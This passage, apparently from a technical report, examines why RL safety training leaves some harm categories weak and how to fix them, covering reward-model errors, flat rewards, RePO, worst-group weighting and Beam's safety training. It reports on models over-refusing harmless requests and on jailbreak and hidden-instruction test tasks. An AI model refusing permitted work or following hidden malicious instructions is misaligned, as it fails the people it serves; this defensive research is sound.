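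The prompt format also affects the score. On pairs of everyday moral judgments, one of these models scored 39% when the prompt was a fixed question about whether an action is acceptable, and almost 100% when the prompt asked for a description of an acceptable action. An auditor should therefore present the pairs exactly as the training program does. The auditor can also test small changes to the answers, and *Reward Auditor* (2025) reports weaknesses in nearly all the reward models it covers on two sets of safety pairs.

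A second model is a poor substitute for human labels because it can miss the same harmful answers as the first. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Jev confidently rated as harmless 30 of the 267 answers that people had labelled harmful. Two other safety classifiers missed 15 and 16 of those 30, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent of Jev's. Human labels can also be unreliable. When two people labelled 200 answers from the later training runs, they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

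Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified model, a wrong score for an answer has almost no effect if the model rarely gives that answer. They also show that scoring a mediocre answer too low can speed up training, because the model might otherwise settle on it and take very long to find a better one. A reply that refuses and then supplies some of the harmful detail could be such an answer. Accuracy measures that account for the different effects of errors usually predicted the results of RL better than ordinary accuracy, though sometimes still weakly. These findings are a good reason to take the test pairs from the model's own answers instead of a public benchmark.

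### Alignment resistance

Reward models can also disagree with the data that trained them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) calls the share of preference pairs on which this happens "alignment resistance". The term describes the reward model, not the language model it trains. The paper compares two versions of a small open reward model, one trained with 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness and one trained without them.

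Agreement with people rose from 57% to 74%, leaving alignment resistance at 26%. For further comparison, GPT-4 Turbo labelled whether each answer was helpful and whether it was harmful. The last column covers only pairs where these labels favoured one answer.

| Reward model and human choice | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed before and after training | 48% | 86% |
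| Agreed only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Disagreed before and after | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed only before training | 8% | 47% |

GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the reward model on about two-thirds of the pairs where the reward model never agreed with people. It also had no preference on 73% of all pairs, and many of the paired answers were hard to tell apart. Part of the 26% therefore reflects noisy human choices, so the 26% is not an error rate.

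Revel and colleagues don't break down their result by topic, but an auditor with the preference data can calculate alignment resistance for each region. If resistance is 26% overall and 45% in the weak region, new annotators should label a sample of the disputed pairs without seeing the old labels. If they agree with the reward model, the old labels were wrong or arbitrary, and if they agree with the old labels, the reward model failed to learn the region.

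### When strong pressure makes a region worse

A reward that is wrong throughout a region of prompts can do more harm the harder the model trains on it. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a theoretical working paper, studies feedback that is systematically biased on some fraction of prompts. In one part of the setup, the model picks the first of two answers with probability $\sigma(\lambda s)$, where $s$ is the learned score in that answer's favour and $\lambda$ is the strength of optimization.

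Suppose the first answer is always the better one. The learned score is $+1$ on 90% of prompts and $-1$ on the other 10%, where the feedback was reversed. The model then gives the better answer at these rates:

| Strength $\lambda$ | Correct feedback | Reversed feedback | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 68% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 86% |

A wrong reward can make one region steadily worse while the overall average keeps improving. By the end, nearly all the answers in that region are bad and receive similar rewards, so its groups stop providing a training signal, as in a region that never had one. You can still tell the two cases apart from the training log. The reward was wrong if the region's average reward and failure rate both rose during training, and the signal was weak if neither changed.

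Gaikwad also argues that a flag for the affected prompts would solve the problem, because the learner could then collect more feedback on those prompts and take a majority vote. This works only if the new feedback is more reliable than the old. Reversed labels look exactly like honest labels from people with the opposite preference, so collecting more of them makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

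### A reward too flat to teach

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still make training slow, because the gradient shrinks as the standard deviation of the reward model's scores shrinks. Suppose one reward model scores four answers, from worst to best, at 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. Another scores the same answers at 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. The second ranks one of the six pairs wrong, but its scores have 26 times the standard deviation.

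Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a limit on the speed of training. Let $t$ be the time until the average reward on a prompt has risen by a chosen amount. Then

$$t \;\ge\; C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y}[\,r(x,y)\,]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $r$ is the reward used in training, the variance is over the starting model's answers, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over the training prompts. $C$ depends on the size of the rise, the answer length, the KL weight and the model. A thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove this, because the gradient might grow quickly. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives are small as well, so the gradient can't grow fast.

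The limit holds even if we measure progress by the true reward, meaning what people want. A second theorem covers a simplified model with a separate parameter for every answer. For any starting model of this kind, some perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and some almost completely inaccurate one raises it fast. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good answer and misranks nearly everything else.

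Neither theorem shows that training will be uneven. The formula averages the variance over all training prompts, so a flat region in an otherwise varied dataset barely changes the limit, and carry-over from training on other prompts could still improve that region.

The experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and general instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, served as the true reward. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models to imitate it, each on a different mixture of answers from Pythia and from other models. They also made a flattened copy of ArmoRM, which ranks all answers in the same order but with smaller gaps between their scores. The table shows four of the seven rewards.

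| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only from Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Learned only from other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% |
| Flattened copy of the true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

Training with the flattened copy raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with one learned reward model did better than training with the true reward. That advantage fades with longer training, because the true reward levels off sooner under a learned model and may start to fall.

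After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on Pythia's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from very few reward models, one of which the researchers had deliberately flattened. "Perfect accuracy" here means only agreement with ArmoRM, which Ghazaryan and Dönmez found to be right on 76% of their discrimination pairs.

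The best reward model also differed between language models, because reward variance depends on which answers the language model gives. An auditor therefore has to measure the reward spread (the standard deviation of the rewards for one prompt) on the developer's own starting checkpoint. If the region's spread on that checkpoint was about the same as in the safe regions, a flat reward is not the cause.

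A small spread can arise because the reward model fails to separate good answers from bad ones or because the language model produces only one kind. To tell which, the auditor writes a few good and bad answers for each prompt and scores them with the reward model. If the good ones score far higher, the reward model works and the language model is not producing good answers. If all the scores are close, the reward model is failing to separate them.

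Multiplying the rewards by a constant does not fix a flat reward, because it amplifies the noise in the gradient estimate along with the signal. In preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues, it did not change the trends. GRPO's own rescaling also amplifies the noise, so under GRPO a flat reward leads more to noisy updates than to small ones. To measure the noise, the auditor can reword answers without changing their content and see how much the scores change.

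### Interference and competing objectives

If the region had enough prompts and an accurate, well-spread reward, the next cause to check is interference. The side run on the region alone rules out interference if the failure rate stays the same.

Competing objectives can affect the reward for a single prompt. Suppose the total reward is a helpfulness score plus a harmlessness score. A harmful answer gets 5 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a refusal gets 1 and 3. Each score is reasonable on its own, but the harmful answer gets the higher total, 5 to 4. To detect this, the auditor compares the harmlessness score's accuracy on the labelled pairs with the total reward's accuracy on the same pairs. If the harmlessness score is 88% accurate and the total only 60%, the objectives conflict. If the two accuracies are about equal, the rewards for this region do not conflict.

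Helpfulness training on other prompts could still weaken refusals, and testing for this requires a comparison run without it. Lee and colleagues compared two rewards, with two runs of each per model. Both rewards scored responses to harmful prompts for safety and penalized refusals of harmless prompts, but only one also scored helpfulness on the harmless prompts. A Llama model with eight billion parameters had a lower attack success rate in the runs with the helpfulness score (1.7% and 3.3%) than in the runs without it (4.0% and 15.3%). For a Qwen model, the rate was lower with the helpfulness score in one pair of runs and higher in the other. The helpfulness score therefore didn't consistently weaken safety in this setup.

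An auditor without access to the rewards can still remove any part of the prompt that discourages refusal, such as an instruction to start the answer with agreement. If the failures continue, the removed text was not the cause.

### Less effort by the developer

Developer effort is the hardest cause to rule out, because it acts through the others. A developer who cares most about biological weapons will write more prompts on them, pay for better labels, check the reward more carefully and add filters. UK AISI names such differences in investment as one reason for the uneven safeguards it finds. Testing the model without its filters removes their part of the effect. To check the rest, the auditor needs the developer's records of labelling, adversarial testing and training runs for each region. Effort is not the cause if the unsafe region received about as much of each as the safe regions did.

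Differences in effort also make the training log harder to interpret. Regions that get more effort may end up with both more training signal and better behaviour, so the two would be correlated even if the signal had no effect. Ruling this out requires assigning the signal to regions at random.

### A worked case

Suppose an agent has access to a company's customer database. In tests, it exports records for 30% of the requests it should refuse. Its failure rate is about 3% in other regions, which have around 2,000 training prompts each.

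The auditor first samples eight answers to every training prompt in the region. If each prompt fails about 30% of the time, only 6% of the groups of eight are all good or all bad. The model is then giving both good and bad answers to nearly every prompt, so a reward that accurately separates them would still provide a training signal. If 30% of the prompts always fail and the rest never do, no group provides a signal, and the auditor has to go back to the starting checkpoint to find out why.

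The table shows five patterns the records could contain. The score gap is how much higher the reward model scores written good answers than written bad ones. Spread and score gap are both in units of the average spread in the other regions.

| Training prompts | Reward model accuracy | Starting spread | Score gap | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 86% | 1.0 | 2.0 | Missing prompts |
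| 2,000 | 41% | 1.0 | −0.5 | Wrong reward |
| 2,000 | 86% | 0.1 | 0.2 | Reward too flat |
| 2,000 | 86% | 0.1 | 2.0 | Good answers too rare at the start |
| 2,000 | 86% | 1.0 | 2.0 | Interference or a competing objective |

With 200 pairs, an accuracy of 41% has an interval of about 34% to 48%, so the reward model in the second row is probably worse than chance. The third and fourth rows support the hypothesis of a weak training signal. In the fifth row, the region started with a normal signal, so a weak signal can explain the failures only if the normal one disappeared early in the run. Real records may fit two rows at once. For example, an accuracy of 52% with a spread of 0.1 would mean that the reward model can hardly distinguish better responses from worse ones in this region.

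These conclusions are still inferences from one training run. The evidence for each becomes much stronger if the developer changes only the suspected cause, trains again and sees the failure rate fall.

### The experiment that would isolate the signal

To show that a weak signal causes weak regions, an experiment has to vary the reward spread and hold everything else equal:

1. Choose ten regions where the starting model fails about equally often, and take the same number of prompts from each. Check that the reward model is about equally accurate in all of them.

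2. Pick five regions at random and multiply their rewards by 0.1. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so accuracy does not change, but the spread falls tenfold.

3. Train with Dr. GRPO, because GRPO's rescaling would undo the change. Leave out the KL penalty, which would otherwise weigh ten times as much against the reward in the flattened regions.

4. Repeat the run with the two halves swapped, so that each region is compared with itself. Use at least three random seeds for each version.

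5. Add runs in which the five regions get no reward at all, to show what carry-over achieves alone.

6. Measure failures and over-refusal on held-out prompts at regular checkpoints, and continue well after the other regions stop improving. If the gap closes late, the flattened regions were slow but not stuck.

If the flattened regions end up with more failures, the weak signal caused the increase. If they do as well as the rest, carry-over from elsewhere made up for the weak signal, at least for this model and these regions.

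Razin and colleagues tested part of this design when they compared ArmoRM with its flattened copy. Accuracy was 100% in both runs, and only the spread of rewards differed. But they flattened the reward for every prompt at once, so the experiment couldn't produce uneven regions. The prompts were also general instructions.

Lee and colleagues used nearly this design to study safety behaviour. They trained the Llama model with GRPO on the same pool of prompts and with the same judge, changing only the form of the reward for harmful prompts. One version used the judge's probability that the answer was safe as the reward, and the other gave a reward of 1 if that probability was above one half and 0 otherwise. Each cell gives the results of two runs.

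| | Probability reward | Yes-or-no reward |
|---|---|---|
| Silent groups on harmful prompts | 75%, 70% | 92%, 92% |
| Harmful answers, first 50 steps | 10.3%, 13.9% | 17.1%, 19.5% |
| Harmful answers, steps 150–299 | 3.0%, 4.0% | 16.5%, 12.4% |
| Final attack success rate on HarmBench (28.7% before training) | 4.0%, 15.3% | 16.3%, 16.7% |

The reward with more silent groups produced less improvement, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weaker signal, because rounding the reward to 0 or 1 also removes information about which answers are less harmful. For example, two answers with harm probabilities of 2% and 45% get the same reward. The final attack rates are also unstable. In the second run with the probability reward, the rate rose from 1.3% to 15.3% over the last hundred steps.

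Under the yes-or-no reward, harmful answers that the judge confidently passed became more common, by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points on medical and mental-health prompts but only 1.1 and 1.2 points on the rest. Lee and colleagues made this split after seeing the data, and the increase on health prompts was significant with only one of their two reference judges. They count silent groups across all harmful prompts together, so those counts can't show whether health prompts received less signal than others.

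The full design would need little compute at this scale. Each of these runs took about six hours on one GPU, so the two swapped versions with three seeds each would take about 36 GPU-hours, and the runs without reward would bring the total to about 72.

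## Changing the training so that weak regions improve

A developer who has found a weak region and its probable cause can change the objective so that good behaviour elsewhere no longer makes up for failures in that region. They can also change which prompts the model trains on and how varied its answers to them are when RL starts.

Adding more safety RL does not by itself give even results. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety RL, and measures how much computation an attack needs to succeed. With the extra training, attacks needed much more computation for harassment and misinformation, but only slightly more or no more in some other categories. In the safety-trained model, the computation needed differed about fivefold between harassment and cybercrime. The paper suggests unbalanced training data as the likely reason, since safety datasets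 cover some kinds of harm more than three times as heavily as others.

### A limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained separate models to score helpfulness and harm. Annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked the two answers in each pair once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model $R$ learned from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model $C$ learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, and gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

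The goal was to maximize the reward while keeping $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every answer. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with RL, so they limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

Here $d$ is a constant that the developer can raise to make the limit stricter. Training alternates between two updates. The first adjusts the language model to increase $R - \lambda C$. The second raises the weight $\lambda$ if the average cost is above the limit and lowers it if the average is below. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess the right balance between helpfulness and safety in advance.

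Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, point out that a model can meet a limit on average cost while giving unsafe answers, because safe answers offset them. They call this safety compensation. For example, if the limit is zero and two answers have costs of −10 and +5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit although the second answer is unsafe. If every safe answer has a cost of −10 and every unsafe one +5, two thirds of the answers can be unsafe before the average rises above zero.

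The training procedure makes this worse. While $\lambda$ is positive, turning a refusal with a cost of −10 into a sterner one at −15 counts as much as bringing an unsafe answer from +5 down to 0. Once the average cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, so training puts less pressure on the answers that are still unsafe.

### A penalty on every unsafe answer

Peng and colleagues propose Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which replaces the cost with $\{C\}^+ = \max(C, 0)$. The model is trained to maximize

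$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda\,\{C(x,y)\}^+\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The answer with a cost of −10 now counts as 0 and the one with +5 still counts as 5, so the safe answer no longer offsets the unsafe one. Each training step works like this:

1. Sample an answer to each prompt in the batch, and score it with the reward model and the cost model.
2. Split the batch into safe answers, with a cost of zero or less, and unsafe ones.
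3. Train on the safe answers for helpfulness alone. For the unsafe answers, use the helpfulness objective minus $\lambda$ times the cost objective, divided by $1 + \lambda$.
4. Increase $\lambda$ in proportion to the batch's average of $\{C\}^+$, up to a fixed maximum.

Unlike the weight in Safe RLHF, $\lambda$ never falls. A larger $\lambda$ shifts the update from helpfulness to safety without making it much larger, because of the division in the third step. Ignoring two fixed scaling constants, the cost has 50% of the weight when $\lambda$ is 1 and 94% when $\lambda$ is 15, the maximum for one of the models.

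Peng and colleagues prove that with no maximum on $\lambda$, this objective is equivalent to forbidding every unsafe answer. No language model can meet that condition, because language models give every possible text a nonzero probability. With a maximum, RePO strongly penalizes unsafe answers but does not guarantee that the model will never produce one.

### Results with RePO

The experiments used two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. For comparison, Peng and colleagues tested Safe RLHF and SACPO, a variant of DPO that trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other.

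| Model and method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
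| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF rows show safety compensation on test prompts. The Llama model's average cost was well below the limit of zero, yet 23% of its answers were unsafe.

The training logs show the same thing. Peng and colleagues chose a set of prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. RePO improved safety on these prompts, but Safe RLHF didn't. Near the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO. These results are averaged over five runs with different seeds. They don't show whether the same prompts kept failing, so the unsafe answers could come from one weak region or be scattered across all the prompts.

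The comparison with Safe RLHF doesn't isolate the effect of the rectified penalty, although Peng and colleagues treat it as if it does. For Llama, the learning rate was 2.5 times higher with RePO than with Safe RLHF. For Alpaca, the table compares RePO with models that other researchers had trained and published. The cost model that scored the test answers had also guided the training. On a mostly different set of prompts, GPT-4o rated a much larger share of answers unsafe, though it also ranked RePO first. The helpfulness score is an average on prompts from a safety dataset, so it doesn't show how often the model refuses harmless requests.

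### Limits that hold with high probability

Even if the average cost is below the limit on the training prompts, it may be above the limit on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this by holding back some prompts for a final test. They train the model under a deliberately stricter limit, then calculate an upper bound on its average cost from the $m$ held-back prompts:

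$$\bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

In 30 trials with an accepted error of 10%, the procedure never returned a model that violated the limit. But every candidate passed, so the trials didn't show whether the test would reject a bad one. In single runs with stricter limits of −9 and −12, the new method met the limit and Safe RLHF did not.

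The guarantee still applies only to the average cost. Suppose a model has a cost of −10 on 95% of prompts and +5 on a region containing the other 5%, for an average of −9.25. With 4,000 test prompts and an accepted error of 10%, the upper bound is about −9.18, so the model passes easily although it fails on every prompt in that region. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains, which isn't true of jailbreaks.

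Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare their Llama model with a Safe RLHF model in eight categories of harm. Their model won at least as often as it lost in every category. The percentages are consistent with a total of 83 prompts, or about ten per category, which is too few to show that the weakest category improved.

The method would suit uneven alignment better if the final test covered each region separately, so that a strong region couldn't cancel out a weak one. It would also help if the test counted failures instead of averaging costs, because a very safe answer can cancel out an unsafe one in an average.

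### The objection that limits on single answers are brittle

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues against limits on individual answers because enforcing safety on every sample would mean optimizing against the single worst case, which it calls "brittle max-violation optimization". Its method also has a rectified penalty, but the penalty applies only when the average cost is above the limit. A model with costs of −10 and +5 would receive no penalty, so safety compensation remains possible.

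The objection is strongest against a method that trains only on the worst answer, because one scoring error could determine the whole update. RePO averages its penalties over the batch, so one wrongly flagged answer in 128 has a small effect.

But RePO is still sensitive to frequent errors in the cost model. Suppose an acceptable answer has a true cost of −1, and the cost model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The cost model will flag the answer as unsafe 31% of the time, and the average penalty will be 0.40 instead of zero. Errors in opposite directions cancel out under an average limit, but not under RePO. Because $\lambda$ never falls under RePO, such errors alone can push it to its maximum. The model being trained may then start refusing requests it should answer.

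Pandit and colleagues also explain that a cost model might make such errors because ranking pairs of answers forces it to give one of two harmless answers a higher cost. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a harmless answer's cost above zero. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the answer is that it can't be done without a lockpick. The Safe RLHF cost model rates this harmless reply as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues instead train their cost model directly on safe and unsafe labels. A developer planning to use RePO should therefore check whether a cost of zero separates safe answers from unsafe ones in each region.

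### Giving the worst group more weight

Other methods give more weight to whichever group is doing worst. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) developed one for people who disagree about what a good answer is. They train a separate reward model for each group, then train the language model to maximize the average reward of the worst-off group. In one experiment, most of the simulated people wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. With a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. The paper also proves a lower bound on the loss to a group. This bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the feedback shrinks.

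Applying this method directly to prompt regions could favour the wrong one, because a reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts. Using failure rates on the probe prompts to identify the worst region is safer.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid separate reward models by applying the idea to DPO. (They abbreviate the method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization.) Their groups can be people, topics or tasks. The objective is to minimize the DPO loss of the worst group:

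$$\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ holds the preference pairs of group $g$. Switching abruptly from one group to another would make training unstable, so the method gives each group a weight that grows exponentially with its accumulated loss, after correcting for group size. If three regions have accumulated losses of 1, 1.5 and 4.5, and the step size for the weights is 0.5, the weights are 12%, 16% and 72%.

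Simulations with two groups show when adaptive weights help. When the groups differed only in how much data they had, weighting each example by the inverse of its group's size produced most of the improvement. When the groups had equal amounts of data but one was harder to learn, that weighting did nothing, and only adaptive weights helped. A developer who has ruled out missing prompts therefore has more reason to try adaptive weights.

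The researchers then ran an experiment on opinions rather than safety, using a close relative of DPO to train Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Across five seeds, the adaptive weights improved the worst group's loss and accuracy and narrowed the gap between groups. Most of the extra weight went to two groups that had been behind from the start. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, neither of which was short of data.

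A high loss can also come from contradictory labels. If a random 30% of a region's pairs have the wrong answer marked as better, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.61, while a region with clean labels can get close to zero. The noisy region would then keep gaining weight, although more training there can't help. Ramesh and colleagues warn that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance, and they offer a setting that balances worst-group and average performance. Capping the weight of any one region would also limit the problem.

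*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds this kind of weighting to Group Relative Policy Optimization. The method sorts prompts into groups by difficulty during training, so the developer doesn't have to define the groups by topic. In safety training, grouping by difficulty alone could put prompts from a weak region in the same group as hard prompts from other regions.

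### When no change of objective is enough

None of these objectives gives the model anything to learn from when all its sampled answers are equally bad. Suppose eight answers to a fraud request each have a cost of 5, and $\lambda$ is 15. Every answer then has a penalty of 75, which is also the average, so each advantage is zero. It stays zero if $\lambda$ or the region's weight is raised. RePO uses PPO-style training with a separate network that predicts the cost, but the result is the same once the network's predictions are accurate.

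A graded cost helps if some bad answers are less bad than others. If one of the eight answers has a cost of 4, it gets a smaller penalty, so training will favour it. This could eventually lead to an acceptable answer, or just to a milder harmful one.

Worst-group DPO can still teach the model something in such a region, because its good answers come from the dataset and not from the model. Supervised demonstrations also supply good answers, and in experiments by Razin and colleagues, demonstrations for as few as 1% of inputs were enough on some datasets. Another option is to add a hint to the prompt, as in POPE. Dynamic sampling doesn't help, because it drops the prompts in such a region.

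### The prompts in Beam's safety training

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training for an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection AI trained one specialist model for capabilities and another for safety and alignment, then distilled both into the final model. The safety specialist went through supervised finetuning and then RL.

For the supervised stage, Reflection AI repeatedly trained a model, searched for prompts that made it comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and added those prompts to the data. Another model wrote answers with the safety policy in its prompt. The company then removed the policy from the prompt so the specialist had to learn the reasoning itself.

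The RL stage covered every category of harm in the company's policy, with four kinds of task:

- Single requests, which made up most of the data.
- Longer conversations with at least one harmful turn.
- Jailbreaks, written by people or generated automatically.
- Tool-using tasks with dangerous actions or with malicious instructions hidden in the material.

For a jailbreak, the judge received the plain request behind the disguise, and for a tool-using task, it received the unsafe action. Giving it the plain request addresses the weakness that Yang and colleagues found in judges that read disguised prompts. The model passed on a harmful request if it refused or steered towards something safe, and on a harmless request only if it answered.

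Reflection AI fixed safety tasks at 5% of the specialist's RL mixture, with one harmless task for every five harmful ones. It dropped tasks that the model already handled reliably before RL, to spend the computation on unsolved ones.

During RL, the rate of correct responses to harmful requests rose by 8.3% and the rate of answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5%. During distillation, the first rate fell by 4.4% and the second rose by 9.9%. These are relative changes, not percentage points. The released model's rates are 88.9% and 81.5%. If all the figures come from the same version of the test, and each change is relative to the stage before, the rates were roughly these:

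| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised finetuning | 86% | 83% |
| After RL | 93% | 74% |
| Released model | 88.9% | 81.5% |

Together, the two stages raised the safety rate by about three percentage points and lowered helpfulness on harmless requests by about one point. A developer who looked only at the safety rate after RL would have overestimated the final gain by more than half. All these figures are averages over harm categories, so the weakest category could have improved a great deal or not at all.

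Reflection AI saw the same swing in several rounds of training but didn't establish its cause. The small share of harmless tasks could have contributed. Dropping solved tasks could have too, if it removed many harmless requests that the model already answered. Such a request provides no training signal at the start of RL. If the model later starts refusing it in some samples, the rewards differ and training discourages the refusals, but only if the request is still in the mixture.

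Model size also affected the trade-off. In an earlier round, moving from a specialist with 100 billion parameters to one with 501 billion, on the same data, cut over-refusal by 48.7% and lowered the pass rate on harmful requests by 3.1%, both in relative terms.

Dai and colleagues handled solved prompts differently. They ran Safe RLHF three times, and before each run they rebalanced the mixture of solved safety prompts, unsolved safety prompts and prompts unrelated to safety. From the second run on, they also added new attacks that had worked against the current model.

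### Keeping answers varied before RL

Supervised finetuning before RL can make good answers common enough to sample, but too much of it can make the answers nearly identical. For example, if the model then refuses a harmless request 99% of the time, 92% of groups of eight sampled answers contain only refusals, and RL is unlikely to correct this.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, compared light and heavy finetuning before safety RL. Their method, TARS, trains a model to reason about a request before answering it. They first finetuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on about 3,600 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and answers to 1,000 harmful prompts. The examples didn't all have to be safe, since their purpose was to show the model how to reason about such requests. The light version made three passes through the data, while the heavy version made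 six with a learning rate about three times as high.

After the same kind of RL, the lightly trained model had a better trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its more varied answers, particularly on harmless prompts, which gave RL a wider range of answers to reinforce. This fits the theory of reward variance. However, it is one comparison on one small model, and both the number of passes and the learning rate changed.

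The choice of RL prompts also mattered. When Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts, the reward soon stopped rising, the answers became very short, and the model began refusing harmless requests. They then used 2,000 prompts in five mixtures, with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% harmful. A larger share of harmful prompts made the model more resistant to attacks but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Beam's ratio corresponds to 83% harmful prompts, near the top of this range.

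The training rewarded safety on harmful prompts and task completion on harmless ones. Including harmless prompts that looked harmful reduced over-refusal without making the model less safe. The ratio of harmful to harmless prompts had little effect on the safety of models trained with supervised finetuning or DPO, so adjusting it is mainly useful in RL.

### Protecting regions that were fine before

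Training on a weak region can weaken strong ones, and later finetuning can weaken all of them. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained several models for safety and then finetuned them on grade-school mathematics. The further a model moved from its starting point, the more its safety reward fell, though it fell less in larger models.

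Their remedy is to prepare the model in advance by optimizing the lowest reward that any nearby model would get. For one prompt, this replaces the average reward with

$$-\kappa \,\log \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\kappa}\big]$$

where a smaller $\kappa$ gives more weight to bad answers. Models trained this way lost much less of their safety in later finetuning.

The formula gives more weight to improvements in strong regions than in weak ones. With rewards of 0 and 1 and $\kappa = 0.5$, raising a prompt's success rate from 90% to 100% improves the objective by 0.25, while raising it from 0% to 10% improves it by only 0.05. The formula is therefore a poor choice for repairing a weak region, though a developer could use it afterwards to keep the region from getting worse.

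### An order of steps

The following order combines results from separate experiments, none of which tested it as a whole.

1. Correct the reward first. If the reward model or cost model prefers bad answers in the region, every later step will make the region worse. For RePO, also check where the cost model puts its zero.

2. Add missing prompts, covering single requests, conversations, jailbreaks and tool use. For each harmful prompt, write a harmless one on the same topic, and include some that look harmful but aren't.

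3. Sample eight answers to each of the region's prompts. If most groups contain only unacceptable answers, finetune lightly on a small set of demonstrations, preferably ones that explain their reasons. Stop when about half the groups have mixed rewards, which happens at a success rate of around 8% if all the prompts are alike.

4. Run RL on the full mixture, not on the weak region alone. Keep some solved prompts from every region, both harmful and harmless, so that the model gets a correction if it starts to fail on them.

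5. Change the objective only if the region has mixed rewards and still lags behind. Try a penalty on each unsafe answer if good answers are offsetting bad ones, or extra weight for the region if other regions dominate the updates. Limit the extra weight to, say, three times the region's normal share.

6. Change one thing at a time, and keep a control run without the change. Otherwise the developer won't know which change worked.

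### When to stop

The developer should set three limits before training and check them at regular checkpoints:

- *The worst region.* Use the 2% standard from the category tests, which allows 12 failures in 1,000 harmful prompts. Every region has to pass, including the one that was worst at the last checkpoint.
- *Over-refusal.* With a maximum of 5% and 300 harmless prompts per region, a region passes if the model refuses 8 or fewer.
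- *Regions that were fine before.* Compare the same prompts before and after training. If 12 harmful prompts newly fail in a region and only 3 newly pass, a split at least this uneven in that direction would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Retest the region on new prompts before concluding that it got worse.

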